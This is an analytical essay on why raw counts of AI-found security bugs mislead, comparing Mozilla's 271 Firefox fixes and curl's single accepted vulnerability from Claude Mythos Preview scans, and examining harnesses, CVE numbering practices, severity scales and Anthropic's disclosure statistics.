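# Why raw bug counts mislead when AI vulnerability finding is compared across codebases

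## What does it mean that an AI found a vulnerability?

In spring 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release of its web browser, Firefox. The same model found one in curl, a small and heavily tested program for transferring data over the internet. Mozilla reported the first figure in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, reported the second in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

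All large programs contain mistakes, and some of those mistakes let an attacker steal data, crash a machine or take control of it. People have hunted for them for decades by reading code and running automated tools, but language models have only recently become much help. Josh Aas, in ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), recalls that the AI-written security reports a project received in 2025 were mostly rubbish, whereas by mid-2026 each one probably described a real bug. The totals grew accordingly, and public debate tends to read them as scores for the models, even though Mythos Preview produced both totals above and one is 271 times the other. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, object that this debate uses the word "bug" for several different things and then treats all the counts as equivalent.

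### One flaw, from suspicion to fix

The single curl flaw is a useful example because almost all of its history is public. curl can keep a network connection open after one transfer and reuse it for the next, which is safe only if both transfers require the same security settings. Some protocols, including the email protocols IMAP and SMTP and the file protocol FTP, open a connection in clear text and then upgrade it to encryption with the STARTTLS command. According to curl's advisory *wrong STARTTLS connection reuse* (2026), the code never ran the check that compares the settings for these protocols. For example, a transfer that required verification of the server's certificate could reuse a connection that an earlier transfer had opened without requiring it.

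The scan that found this flaw covered 178,000 lines of code. Several copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session rechecked each suspected flaw against the source before recording it. The report reached curl on 6 May 2026 and listed five findings that the model called "confirmed security vulnerabilities". At that stage all five were candidates, meaning flaws that a tool has reported but no maintainer has assessed. curl's security team spent some hours on them and judged three to be false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The team classed the fourth as an ordinary bug and accepted the fifth as a vulnerability. Stefan Eissing, a curl developer, wrote the fix. On 24 June the project released version 8.21.0 with the fix and published an advisory that rated the flaw Low and identified it as CVE-2026-8286.

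A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Its main purpose, according to the US government's vulnerability database NVD (2022), is to let two parties be sure they are talking about the same flaw, which is different from counting flaws. The organisations that assign the numbers are often the suppliers of the software concerned, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*. curl has had this authority for a few years, and Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026) explains that the project therefore decides whether an issue gets a number. Others may judge the same flaw differently, and Red Hat, a Linux distributor, rates it Important in *CVE-2026-8286*. One number can also cover many flaws, as when Mozilla filed 154 Firefox bugs under a single CVE.

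The case for the curl flaw rested on reading the code, whereas in Firefox the evidence is usually a test that makes the browser misbehave. Anthropic's account of its work with Mozilla describes an example from February 2026 involving an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. After twenty minutes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, the model reported a "use after free", meaning that the browser kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, so an attacker might be able to put other data there. A researcher and then two colleagues reproduced the fault in a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox, and the team filed a report with a description and a patch that the model had drafted. Meanwhile, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked for all the findings in bulk, whether or not anyone had checked them.

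### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave wrongly. It is a vulnerability if someone could use it to do harm. The CVE Program's glossary, as the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation quotes it, defines that harm as damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. An exploit is a working method for doing that harm.

A bug in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video, shows that a coding mistake can exist for years before it becomes a vulnerability, and that the vulnerability can still be hard to exploit. FFmpeg's decoder for the H.264 format divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. The table uses the number 65,535 to mean "no owner yet". This causes no problems with real video, which has only a handful of slices per frame. But if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them is numbered 65,535.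 The decoder then mistakes an empty position for a neighbour in the same slice and writes outside its own memory. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the mistake to 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. Mythos Preview found it sixteen years later. An attacker gains control of only a few stray bytes, and Carlini and colleagues think a working exploit would be hard to build.

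The total therefore depends heavily on what is counted. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from Opus 4.6. All of them described real bugs, and 22 of those bugs were vulnerabilities. Anthropic then had the model try to write exploits for the 22. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits, which worked only in a test environment without the sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code. The same few weeks of work can thus be reported as 112 bugs, 22 vulnerabilities or 2 exploits. Carlini and colleagues later repeated the exploit experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. A count of vulnerabilities would not show this enormous change in ability. Mozilla generally rates a bug's severity without writing an exploit. It rates a bug as high when a recognised kind of memory error occurs, and assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort.

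The line between bug and vulnerability is more contested. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts 41 of them as real problems but only five as vulnerabilities, a confirmation rate of 11%. curl had by then raised its requirements somewhat. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but thought they used the label "vulnerability" far too readily.

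### How people searched before, and what a harness adds

People had already searched the code with other methods before they used language models. The most productive of these methods is probably fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. For FFmpeg, the inputs are millions of randomly generated video files. OSS-Fuzz, a free service, continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, though GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* warns that serious flaws can outlast years of it. Random inputs rarely trigger faults that need an elaborate or very specific set-up. For years, fuzzers missed a Firefox bug that required an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows attached to a cell with an unusual setting.

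Fuzzing works best with a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs. A program may write outside its memory without crashing, but AddressSanitizer, the best-known sanitizer, reports the error when it occurs. It is just as useful for checking a model's claims. Carlini and colleagues say that it perfectly separates real memory bugs from hallucinated ones, which is one reason they focus on such bugs. A sanitizer could not have settled the curl case, because there was no memory error and the question was whether curl should have reused the connection.

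Static analysis searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. It can cover a whole codebase (the entire source code of one project) quickly, but it raises many false alarms. In a security audit, specialists spend a fixed period reviewing the code, now often with the help of AI. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably using OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026 counts one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

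Mozilla's first attempts with language models resembled static analysis. Its engineers had models such as GPT-4 read risky code and report what looked wrong, but false alarms made the method useless at scale. Mozilla attributes the improvement since then to the harness, the software around a model that gives it code, tools and tests and filters what it reports. With a harness, the model can write and run a test for a suspected bug, and discard the finding if the test doesn't trigger the bug.

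The harness that Carlini and colleagues used starts an isolated container holding the program and its source code, then gives the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis and runs the program. It can also add debugging code. It ends with either a bug report or a statement that there is no bug. Many copies work at once, each on a different file. Before they start, the model ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain something interesting, and the copies begin with the highest-ranked files. Another copy then reads each report and judges whether the bug is "real and interesting". Mozilla built its own version on top of its fuzzing systems and connected it to the rest of its bug-handling process, from removing duplicates to shipping fixes. More than a hundred people contributed code to the effort. "The AI found 271 vulnerabilities"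 is shorthand for what the model, the software around it and these people produced together.

### Four factors behind a total

The steps above fit into one line of arithmetic:

**expected count = residual pool × share of the code searched × detection probability × share accepted as vulnerabilities**

The residual pool is the number of latent vulnerabilities, those still in the code that nobody has reported, after earlier searches and fixes. ISRG describes a program as having a finite, unknown number X of vulnerabilities. Fixing one leaves X−1, unless the fix or another change introduces a new one. The second factor accounts for the fact that most searches examine only part of the code. Mozilla, for example, points its system at chosen files and functions. Detection probability is the chance that the search finds a given latent vulnerability in the code it examines. The last factor is the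 share of the flaws found that the maintainers accept as vulnerabilities under their own rules.

The formula follows from adding up each latent vulnerability's chance of lying in the searched code, being noticed there and then being accepted, which gives the expected total. The product is exact only if the second factor is the share of latent vulnerabilities that lies in the searched code, which can be far larger than the share of lines. If a tool starts with the riskiest files, a tenth of the lines might hold half of the vulnerabilities.

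Pesoli and colleagues calculate the same total by multiplying the number of candidates by the fraction that are confirmed. For curl that is 5 × 1/5 = 1. Anyone can observe both numbers, but they explain little. A tool that raises more false alarms has more candidates and a lower confirmation rate, but the same total. The four-factor version shows where the total comes from, but it requires the size of the pool, which nobody knows. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *SoK*, a review of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research. They settle for grading systems by the share of delivered results that prove correct, because the vulnerabilities that a system misses in real software are unknown.

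Detection probability is the only one of the four factors that is close to what people mean by the quality of a model. Models can be compared on it directly when everything else stays fixed. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the crashes on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the two mildest grades about 250 to 275 times and Mythos Preview 595 times. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. The models searched the same code and their scores didn't depend on maintainers, so the difference is evidence about the models. But detection probability also depends on how the search is set up. A model that can test its suspicions will catch flaws that it would miss or misjudge by reading alone. Mozilla credits its sudden success to both better models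 and better harnesses, and gives no way to tell how much each contributed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong model detects 60% of the latent vulnerabilities in the code it examines and a weak model detects 15%. One codebase has been fuzzed for years and has 20 latent vulnerabilities left, and a search covers half of them. Another codebase has had little attention and has 100 latent vulnerabilities, and a search covers 40% of them. Both projects accept half of what the models find.

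| Expected count | Well-searched codebase | Little-searched codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 20 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 | 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12 |
| Weak model | 20 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 100 × 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 3 |

If the strong model searches only the first codebase and the weak model only the second, each can expect to find three vulnerabilities, so they would appear equal by raw count. The fourfold difference between them appears only within a column, where both models search the same code. The same model can also produce even more widely differing counts in two codebases, because the factors multiply. If one codebase has a pool thirty times as large, is searched three times as fully, and has rules that accept three times as large a share, it yields 270 times as many vulnerabilities.

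## What did the Firefox and curl scans find in spring 2026?

The Firefox and curl scans were not designed to be compared. Mozilla's total came from several months of work on the browser with two Anthropic models, while curl's came from a single report that someone outside the project produced in early May.

### Firefox before Mythos Preview

In late 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's researchers wanted a harder test and chose Firefox, which they considered one of the best-tested open-source projects in the world. They collected past Firefox CVEs and had the next model, Opus 4.6, look for the same flaws in old versions of the browser. It found a high percentage of them, but the researchers weren't sure how far to trust this result because the model might have seen some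 of those flaws in its training data. They therefore moved on to the current version of Firefox to look for unreported flaws, which could not have been in that data.

The search started in the JavaScript engine, which can be analysed separately from the rest of the browser and is especially exposed to attackers. It then spread to other areas. In two weeks the team scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla the 112 reports that contained 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these high severity, seven moderate and one low, according to The Hacker News (2026), which dates the two weeks to January. Anthropic's chart puts all 22 in February, perhaps because it uses the report date. In those two weeks the model found more vulnerabilities than all sources together had reported in any month of 2025.

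The other 90 bugs were of several kinds. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes a number of the less severe findings as assertion failures, in which a check in the code stops the program because something supposedly impossible has happened. Fuzzers have traditionally found bugs of this kind, but the model also found classes of logic errors that fuzzers had missed. Mozilla compared the situation to the early days of fuzzing and expected widely used software to contain a substantial backlog of bugs that had only now become discoverable. If that is right, the first capable model to search a codebase has an advantage over later ones.

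### The 271 bugs in Firefox 150

After fixing the first bugs Anthropic reported, Mozilla built its own harness and tested it with Opus 4.6. The engineers began with sandbox escapes, bugs that let an attacker who already controls the process displaying a web page break into more privileged parts of the browser. They watched the first runs in a terminal and adjusted the prompts. Once the system worked well, they ran it on many temporary virtual machines, each searching one file. Mozilla reports that even Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of previously unknown vulnerabilities this way.

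The system was therefore already running when Mozilla received an early version of Mythos Preview, and switching to the new model was easy. On 21 April, Firefox's chief technology officer Bobby Holley announced in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities from this first evaluation. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out that the public advisory for that release has only 41 CVE entries, because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself into shared entries.

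Mozilla rates a vulnerability as high if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A moderate one would be high except that the victim has to do something unusual and complicated. A low one is a nuisance, for example a crash that does no further harm. On this scale the Mythos Preview bugs look much like the earlier ones:

| Severity | Opus 4.6, Anthropic's scan | Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 |
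|---|---|---|
| High | 14 (64%) | 180 (66%) |
| Moderate | 7 (32%) | 80 (30%) |
| Low | 1 (5%) | 11 (4%) |
| Total | 22 | 271 |

The newer model found far more bugs, but they were no more severe on average. The two models' bugs may still have differed in how hard they were to find, because Mozilla's scale measures how much harm a bug might do. A use-after-free that takes a morning to spot gets the same rating as one that everyone has missed for twenty years.

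Mozilla published twelve of the reports behind its recent fixes, much earlier than it normally would, and some describe bugs that had gone unnoticed for 15 years or more. One is a 20-year-old bug in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents, where the browser could reorganise a table in memory while another part of the code was still reading the old copy. Another is a 15-year-old bug in the HTML element that labels a group of form fields. Triggering it required a careful combination of rare conditions in distant parts of the browser. For a third bug, the test had to imitate a malicious name server, a machine that translates web addresses into numbers. These are impressive finds, but Mozilla picked the examples by a process it calls somewhat arbitrary, and it doesn't attribute each one to a particular model.

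Several of the twelve are sandbox escapes, which an attacker can use only after taking over a web page's process by some other means. When searching for these, the model was allowed to modify Firefox's code, as long as the modified code ran only inside the sandbox. Mozilla's bug bounty programme has similar rules for human researchers. An attacker usually needs to chain several vulnerabilities to take over a computer, so the count of 271 does not mean there were 271 separate ways to do so.

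Mozilla also examined the model's failed attempts. In recent years, several researchers had escaped the sandbox through "prototype pollution", which means tampering with the template objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla had responded by freezing these templates by default instead of fixing each case separately. The harness's logs contained many attempts at this kind of escape, and the frozen templates blocked them. An outsider who saw only these attempts might have concluded that the model was weak, even though the same model and harness had found the 271 bugs.

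### Where April's 423 fixes came from

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all its April releases together. Besides the 271, there were 41 that outsiders had reported and 111 that Mozilla had found in other ways or fixed in other releases. It says that these 111 divide roughly into thirds, which gives the following estimates:

| Source of the fix | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
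| Mythos Preview, fixed in other April releases | about 37 |
| Other models in Mozilla's harness | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Outside reporters | 41 |
| All April releases | 423 |

Mythos Preview accounts for about 308 of these, or 73%. Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, so the 271 alone equal almost a year of fixes at that pace.

The increase had started before the Firefox 150 release, though, with Mozilla fixing 60 to 70 security bugs in both February and March 2026. Without the Mythos Preview bugs, April's total would still have been about 115, more than four times a normal month in 2025. Other models found some of these bugs, and some outside reporters had probably used AI too, since Mozilla noticed a significant rise in outside reports over the same months. Other methods might also have found some of the 308 bugs if Mythos Preview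 hadn't found them first. The April figures are good evidence that AI had transformed the search for bugs in Firefox, but weaker evidence of how much of the change was due to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's researchers found 22 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 in a two-week project, while Mozilla found 271 with Mythos Preview using its own system, which the browser's engineers had tuned to their code. The Next Web correctly calculates that the second count is more than twelve times the first, but the difference can't be attributed to the models alone. Mozilla had also used Opus 4.6 in its system and had already fixed some of what it found. Mozilla has not published a comparison of the two models under equal conditions.

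### The curl report of 6 May

Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. For open-source software it worked with the Linux Foundation, whose security project Alpha-Omega offered access to Stenberg. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), nothing happened for weeks after the contract was signed. Then someone who already had access offered to run the scan and send a report. Stenberg readily accepted the offer, expecting to have little time to experiment with prompts anyway, whereas such experiments had been a large part of the work at Mozilla. In its advisory, curl credits the discovery to Andrew Nesbitt, "powered by Mythos".

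Stenberg later published the whole report, under the user name bagder, as *curl security review log* (2026). It opens with the prediction that a search of curl's busiest parts is unlikely to find anything, because curl is one of the most fuzzed and audited programs written in C. The plan was to concentrate on code from the last 90 days, old or obscure protocols such as Gopher and Telnet, error handling, and code for unusual platforms. The model eventually searched the busy parts and found no vulnerabilities there either.

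The work had three phases. The model first read about 55 source files line by line for memory errors and searched the rest of the library for risky patterns. Those files contained about 64,000 of the 178,000 lines, or 36%. This phase found no vulnerabilities. The model then sorted curl's 188 published CVEs into classes, such as wrongly reused connections and missing certificate checks, and looked for the same mistakes in places that the original fixes hadn't touched. This led to three of the five findings. In the last phase, it applied the successful methods more systematically, which led to the other two. It also built curl with five encryption libraries and tested each build with seven certificates, most of them deliberately odd, to see which builds would wrongly accept them.

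All five findings were errors of logic, and all were relatives of mistakes that curl had made before:

| Finding | The model's rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| F1: curl accepts some certificate settings for proxies and then ignores them | Low | A test |
| F2: curl may reuse an SSH connection despite different rules for checking the server | None of its own, an addition to F4 | Reading the code |
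| F3: curl may reuse a STARTTLS connection despite different security settings | Low to medium | Reading the code |
| F4: curl may reuse an SSH connection that another user's key opened | Medium | A test |
| F5: several threads can change a shared list of encrypted-only sites at once | Medium | Reading the code |

The model recommended reporting F3, the flaw behind CVE-2026-8286, last of the five. It put F4 first and had a working demonstration of it. In the demonstration, the model set up a server that accepted only Alice's key, connected with that key, and then started a second transfer with Bob's. The second transfer went through because curl reused Alice's connection. In May, curl's security team still did not accept F4 as a vulnerability, but it did accept F3, for which the model had no demonstration.

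Even a working test could not show whether F4 is a vulnerability, because that depends on what the project has promised its users. This question rarely arises for Firefox's memory errors, because no browser is supposed to write to memory it has already released.

The model was much better at recognising bugs than at deciding which were vulnerabilities. Besides the five findings, Stenberg counts about twenty well-explained bugs with "barely any false positives". The model had made some effort to apply curl's rules to them. For instance, a settings file with 150,000 form fields crashed the command-line tool, but curl's policy is to trust such files, so the log lists the crash as a real bug outside the project's threat model. The model also filed F2 together with F4 to avoid inflating the count. A less cautious report on the same search could easily have listed ten or more bugs as vulnerabilities,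 though curl's team would presumably have rejected most of them.

By the time of this scan, other AI tools, mainly AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had been used on curl for eight to ten months. Stenberg estimates that they led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Each led to more fixes than Mythos Preview. Stenberg considers this natural, because the first tools had more bugs to find and easier ones, and he warns that comparing numbers isn't always fair.

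### Marketing, or a hard target?

Stenberg nevertheless concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview in April as too dangerous for general release. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the tools curl had used before, and thought that any improvement was too small to make a real difference. In the same post, he cautioned that curl is only one repository and that the model may be much better on others.

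A model far ahead of its rivals should find many of the vulnerabilities they missed, so code they have already searched is a reasonable place to look for its advantage. By that standard, one accepted low-severity vulnerability in curl is a disappointing result. The weakness of this argument is that nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the earlier tools had left behind, or how much harder these were to find than the ones already fixed. The argument also relies on one report from one operator, without the repeated tuning that Mozilla's engineers had done.

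Mozilla's experience led Holley to the opposite view. The Firefox team has studied the work of the world's best security researchers for many years, and Holley judged Mythos Preview "every bit as capable". The team had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people could find and the model couldn't, and it had seen no bug that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Holley concluded that the number of defects is finite and that defenders will finally be able to find them all.

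The people making this judgement are well qualified, though they were also working with Anthropic. Their judgement is about how difficult a bug the model can find, not what share of the bugs it finds. Even a brilliant researcher can miss most of the bugs in a codebase. Mozilla said in May that it had not found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

Stenberg and Holley contradict each other less than the headlines suggested, because Holley compared Mythos Preview with human experts while Stenberg compared it with other AI tools. Stenberg has no doubt that AI tools in general are much better at finding security flaws than older code analysers. He predicts that any project that hasn't used them yet will probably find a huge number of flaws, with Mythos or with many of the other models. Firefox was close to being such a project in early 2026. It had gone through years of fuzzing and human review but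 only a few months of searching with capable language models, so Stenberg could have expected a large total there without thinking Mythos Preview exceptional. Holley's post contains no evidence against that view, because it doesn't compare the model with its competitors.

Others replied to Stenberg that curl was an unusually hard target, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry attributed the result to curl's robust security. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg agreed that curl may well be among the most scrutinised programs anywhere, but objected to treating this as luck because it had taken decades of work. Even so, by late May the project already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, presumably including the one from Mythos Preview.

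I find the reply too simple as it stands.

Firefox is also a hard target. Mozilla calls it one of the most scrutinised and security-hardened codebases on the web, and Anthropic chose it for that reason. Its scan still found many more bugs than curl's, so years of testing alone don't explain curl's low total. One possible explanation is that other AI tools had already searched curl for eight to ten months. Another is that curl's code limits the size of its growing buffers, the value of the numbers it reads, and the length of servers' responses. According to the review log, these defences account for the absence of memory errors. The difference may also reflect that curl is a much smaller program with a narrower job.

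Anthropic has since replaced both models in this dispute, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 replaced Mythos Preview in June 2026 and are the same model, except that Fable 5 restricts what users can do with it. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 9 June that Fable 5 was the first model of this class available to the general public. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the newer Opus 5 as cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

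### What differed besides the code

Even if Firefox and curl had contained identical code, the two Mythos Preview scans would probably have produced different totals. The accounts by Mozilla, Stenberg and the review log differ on all of these points:

| | Firefox | curl |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An early version of Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview as available in May |
| Operator | Mozilla's own engineers | Someone outside the project |
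| Preparation | Weeks of tuning with Opus 4.6 | No earlier trial runs on record |
| Timing | An evaluation that ended before the release of Firefox 150 in April | A log begun on 6 May and a report to curl the same day |
| Harness | A system on top of Mozilla's fuzzing tools, with many virtual machines | Parallel copies reading files, and a main session rechecking their findings |
| Choice of code | Files and functions that people and automated signals picked out | About 36% of the lines read closely, pattern searches elsewhere |
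| Target | Bugs that a test could trigger, including sandbox escapes | Memory errors, then relatives of curl's past CVEs |
| Usual evidence | A test that reproduces the bug | A reading of the source code, with tests for some findings |
| Earlier AI searches | A few months, mainly with Opus 4.6 | Eight to ten months, with at least three other tools |
| Judge of the findings | Mozilla, which had run the search itself | curl's security team, which had not |
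| Rule for acceptance | Recognised memory errors count without proof of an exploit | Documented shortcomings do not count |
| Rejected candidates | No published figure | Four out of five |
| Meaning of the total | Bugs fixed in one release | Vulnerabilities accepted from one report |

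## How do the rules for counting change the total?

Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally under shared CVEs, so the 271 Firefox bugs don't have 271 entries in the CVE catalogue. In Firefox 150, three CVEs cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total is 316, which is 45 more than 271, because these CVEs also include bugs found by fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. Three more CVEs credit Anthropic directly. They are for bugs that Anthropic's researchers reported a couple of months earlier, and Mozilla gives each of those its own CVE. Counting only the CVEs credited to Anthropic therefore gives three bugs, none of which is among the 271.

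### How many flaws fit in a CVE?

In April, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted the CVEs credited to Anthropic and found 40, 28 of them in Firefox. VulnCheck cautions that its list is incomplete because the organisations that issue CVEs fill in the credit field in different ways. Mozilla notes that the makers of some other browsers create no CVEs for bugs they find themselves, so this method would miss those bugs.

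curl publishes a separate CVE for each flaw, so counting its CVEs comes much closer to counting flaws. It is strict at an earlier stage, when its team decides whether something is a vulnerability at all. If curl's documentation already describes the behaviour, the answer is normally no, as it was for three of the model's five findings in May.

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, take nearly the opposite approach. According to the kernel documentation, almost any bug at this level of a system might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when someone fixes it. The team that assigns CVE numbers is therefore "overly cautious" and issues them for bug fixes as part of the normal release process. The team numbers only flaws that pose a possible risk to security, according to an article on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, which was responding to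 critics who concluded that the team wanted to flood the catalogue. A possible risk is still a much lower bar than curl's.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a project's own developers use AI to find 60 bugs and then fix them all. Each bug poses a possible security risk, but in 48 cases the documentation already warns users about the behaviour. The figures are invented, and the practices are simplified:

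| Practice | Resulting CVEs |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel: a number for each fix with a possible security risk | 60 |
| curl: a number for each flaw, but none for documented behaviour | 12 |
| Mozilla: internal discoveries grouped in one entry | 1 |
| Some other browsers: no numbers for internal discoveries | 0 |

A single report can also lead to several CVEs. Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software. One entry, for the operating system FreeBSD, combines two flaws in a single attack and has two CVEs. Many projects use advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub alongside or instead of CVEs, and these advisories can overlap even more. Three advisories for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP each list the same three findings.

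### Counting only the serious ones

Counting only high-severity flaws can reduce the influence of these rules, but each project has its own severity scale. Mozilla, for instance, rates recognised memory errors high without building an exploit, because engineers analysing exploitability might wrongly dismiss a dangerous bug, and because they can use the time to find and fix more bugs.

Mozilla also has a critical rating, which it distinguishes from high not on technical grounds but by whether a bug is already public or attackers are known to be using it. None of the 271 bugs was rated critical, as one would expect of bugs that Mozilla found itself, however much damage they could do. Anthropic's dashboard uses "critical" for bugs with the greatest impact, so a combined count of critical vulnerabilities would mix two different definitions.

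Even percentages are hard to compare. Mozilla rated 66% of the 271 Firefox bugs high. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, of which 400, or 20%, were high or critical. Cloudflare's bugs may have been milder on average, or Cloudflare may rate severity more strictly. The report also counts more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities across about 50 partners. That total presumably combines many different scales, and outsiders can't check it because most of the details are still secret.

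### A scan of a thousand projects

Anthropic gives more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. As of 22 May, the scan had produced these numbers:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, candidates that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed candidates that proved to be real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
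| Assessed candidates that proved to be real and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

The same results could be reported as 23,019 vulnerabilities or as 1,094. The larger count includes thousands of claims that nobody had checked. The smaller one leaves out real flaws of lower severity and every candidate still in the queue, so it does not mean that the other 95% of candidates failed.

Six outside security firms did most of the assessments, reproducing each flaw and rating it again. Anthropic then assumed that the remaining high-rated candidates would be confirmed at the same rate, 62.4%. That rate gives about 3,870 for all 6,202 high-rated candidates, so Anthropic announced that the model was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

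This would be a sound estimate if the 1,752 were a random sample. They make up 28% of the high-rated candidates, and with a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be only about two percentage points. But Anthropic doesn't describe them as random, and there are several ways in which they might differ from the others. The firms may have started with the candidates that looked most dangerous, or with those that came with a reliable crash. Anthropic may have sent them the most important projects first. If the model searched the most promising files first, as it did in Carlini and colleagues' harness, the early candidates may also be better than the later ones. Most of these possibilities would make 62.4% too high for the remaining 4,450. If those candidates had only half the rate, the total would be:

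**1,094 + 4,450 × 0.312 ≈ 2,480**

The estimate could also be too low, because it ignores the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, some of which will turn out to be more serious. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 438 such findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report, and had raised 38 of them to high or critical. These 438 are not a random sample either. Having the firms assess even 200 randomly chosen candidates from those not yet assessed would have given a much better estimate of the total, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points for the high-rated group.

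The 90.6% figure for the assessed candidates is what Anthropic calls a true positive rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines this as the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirm as real, including bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers won't fix. It therefore isn't the share of findings that maintainers accept. For example, Anthropic can count a bug outside a project's threat model as a true positive even if the project rejects the report.

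This explains much of the apparent conflict with Mozilla's and curl's experience. By Anthropic's definition, the 112 early Firefox reports would have a true positive rate of 100%, although Mozilla accepted only 20% of them as vulnerabilities. For the 45 reports that curl received in November, the two rates would be 91% and 11%. "Over 90% true positives" and "a tenth accepted" can therefore both be accurate descriptions of the same reports.

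### The ledger and its critics

By 2 November, the dashboard also included findings from newer Claude models, and Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects. Its figures for all severities were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after such a review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, possibly with false positives | 3,225 |
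| Reports to which maintainers had responded | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| CVEs issued | 230 |
| GitHub advisories issued | 503 |

Most of the reports reached maintainers without an outside review, often because the maintainers had asked for all of them. There are too few people to review every candidate. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which Anthropic had been able to review only about 6,000.

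Anthropic also publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. An entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets Anthropic prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. The project and the type of bug appear only when the disclosure period ends. The word "disclosed" can mislead, because Anthropic uses it for flaws it has reported to maintainers, which are not necessarily public, as Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

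Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, is the most persistent critic of these figures. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, and its posts about the ledger end with advertisements for its products. Anthropic has at least as strong an interest in impressive totals. But much of the disagreement is about definitions, which anyone can check.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked in September at the ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings, so they upheld at most 56% (51.3/91.5) of Claude's high and critical ratings. These entries aren't typical of all candidates, because maintainers usually provide a rating only when they publish an advisory. Still, a count of serious vulnerabilities that relies on the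 model's own ratings is probably much too high.

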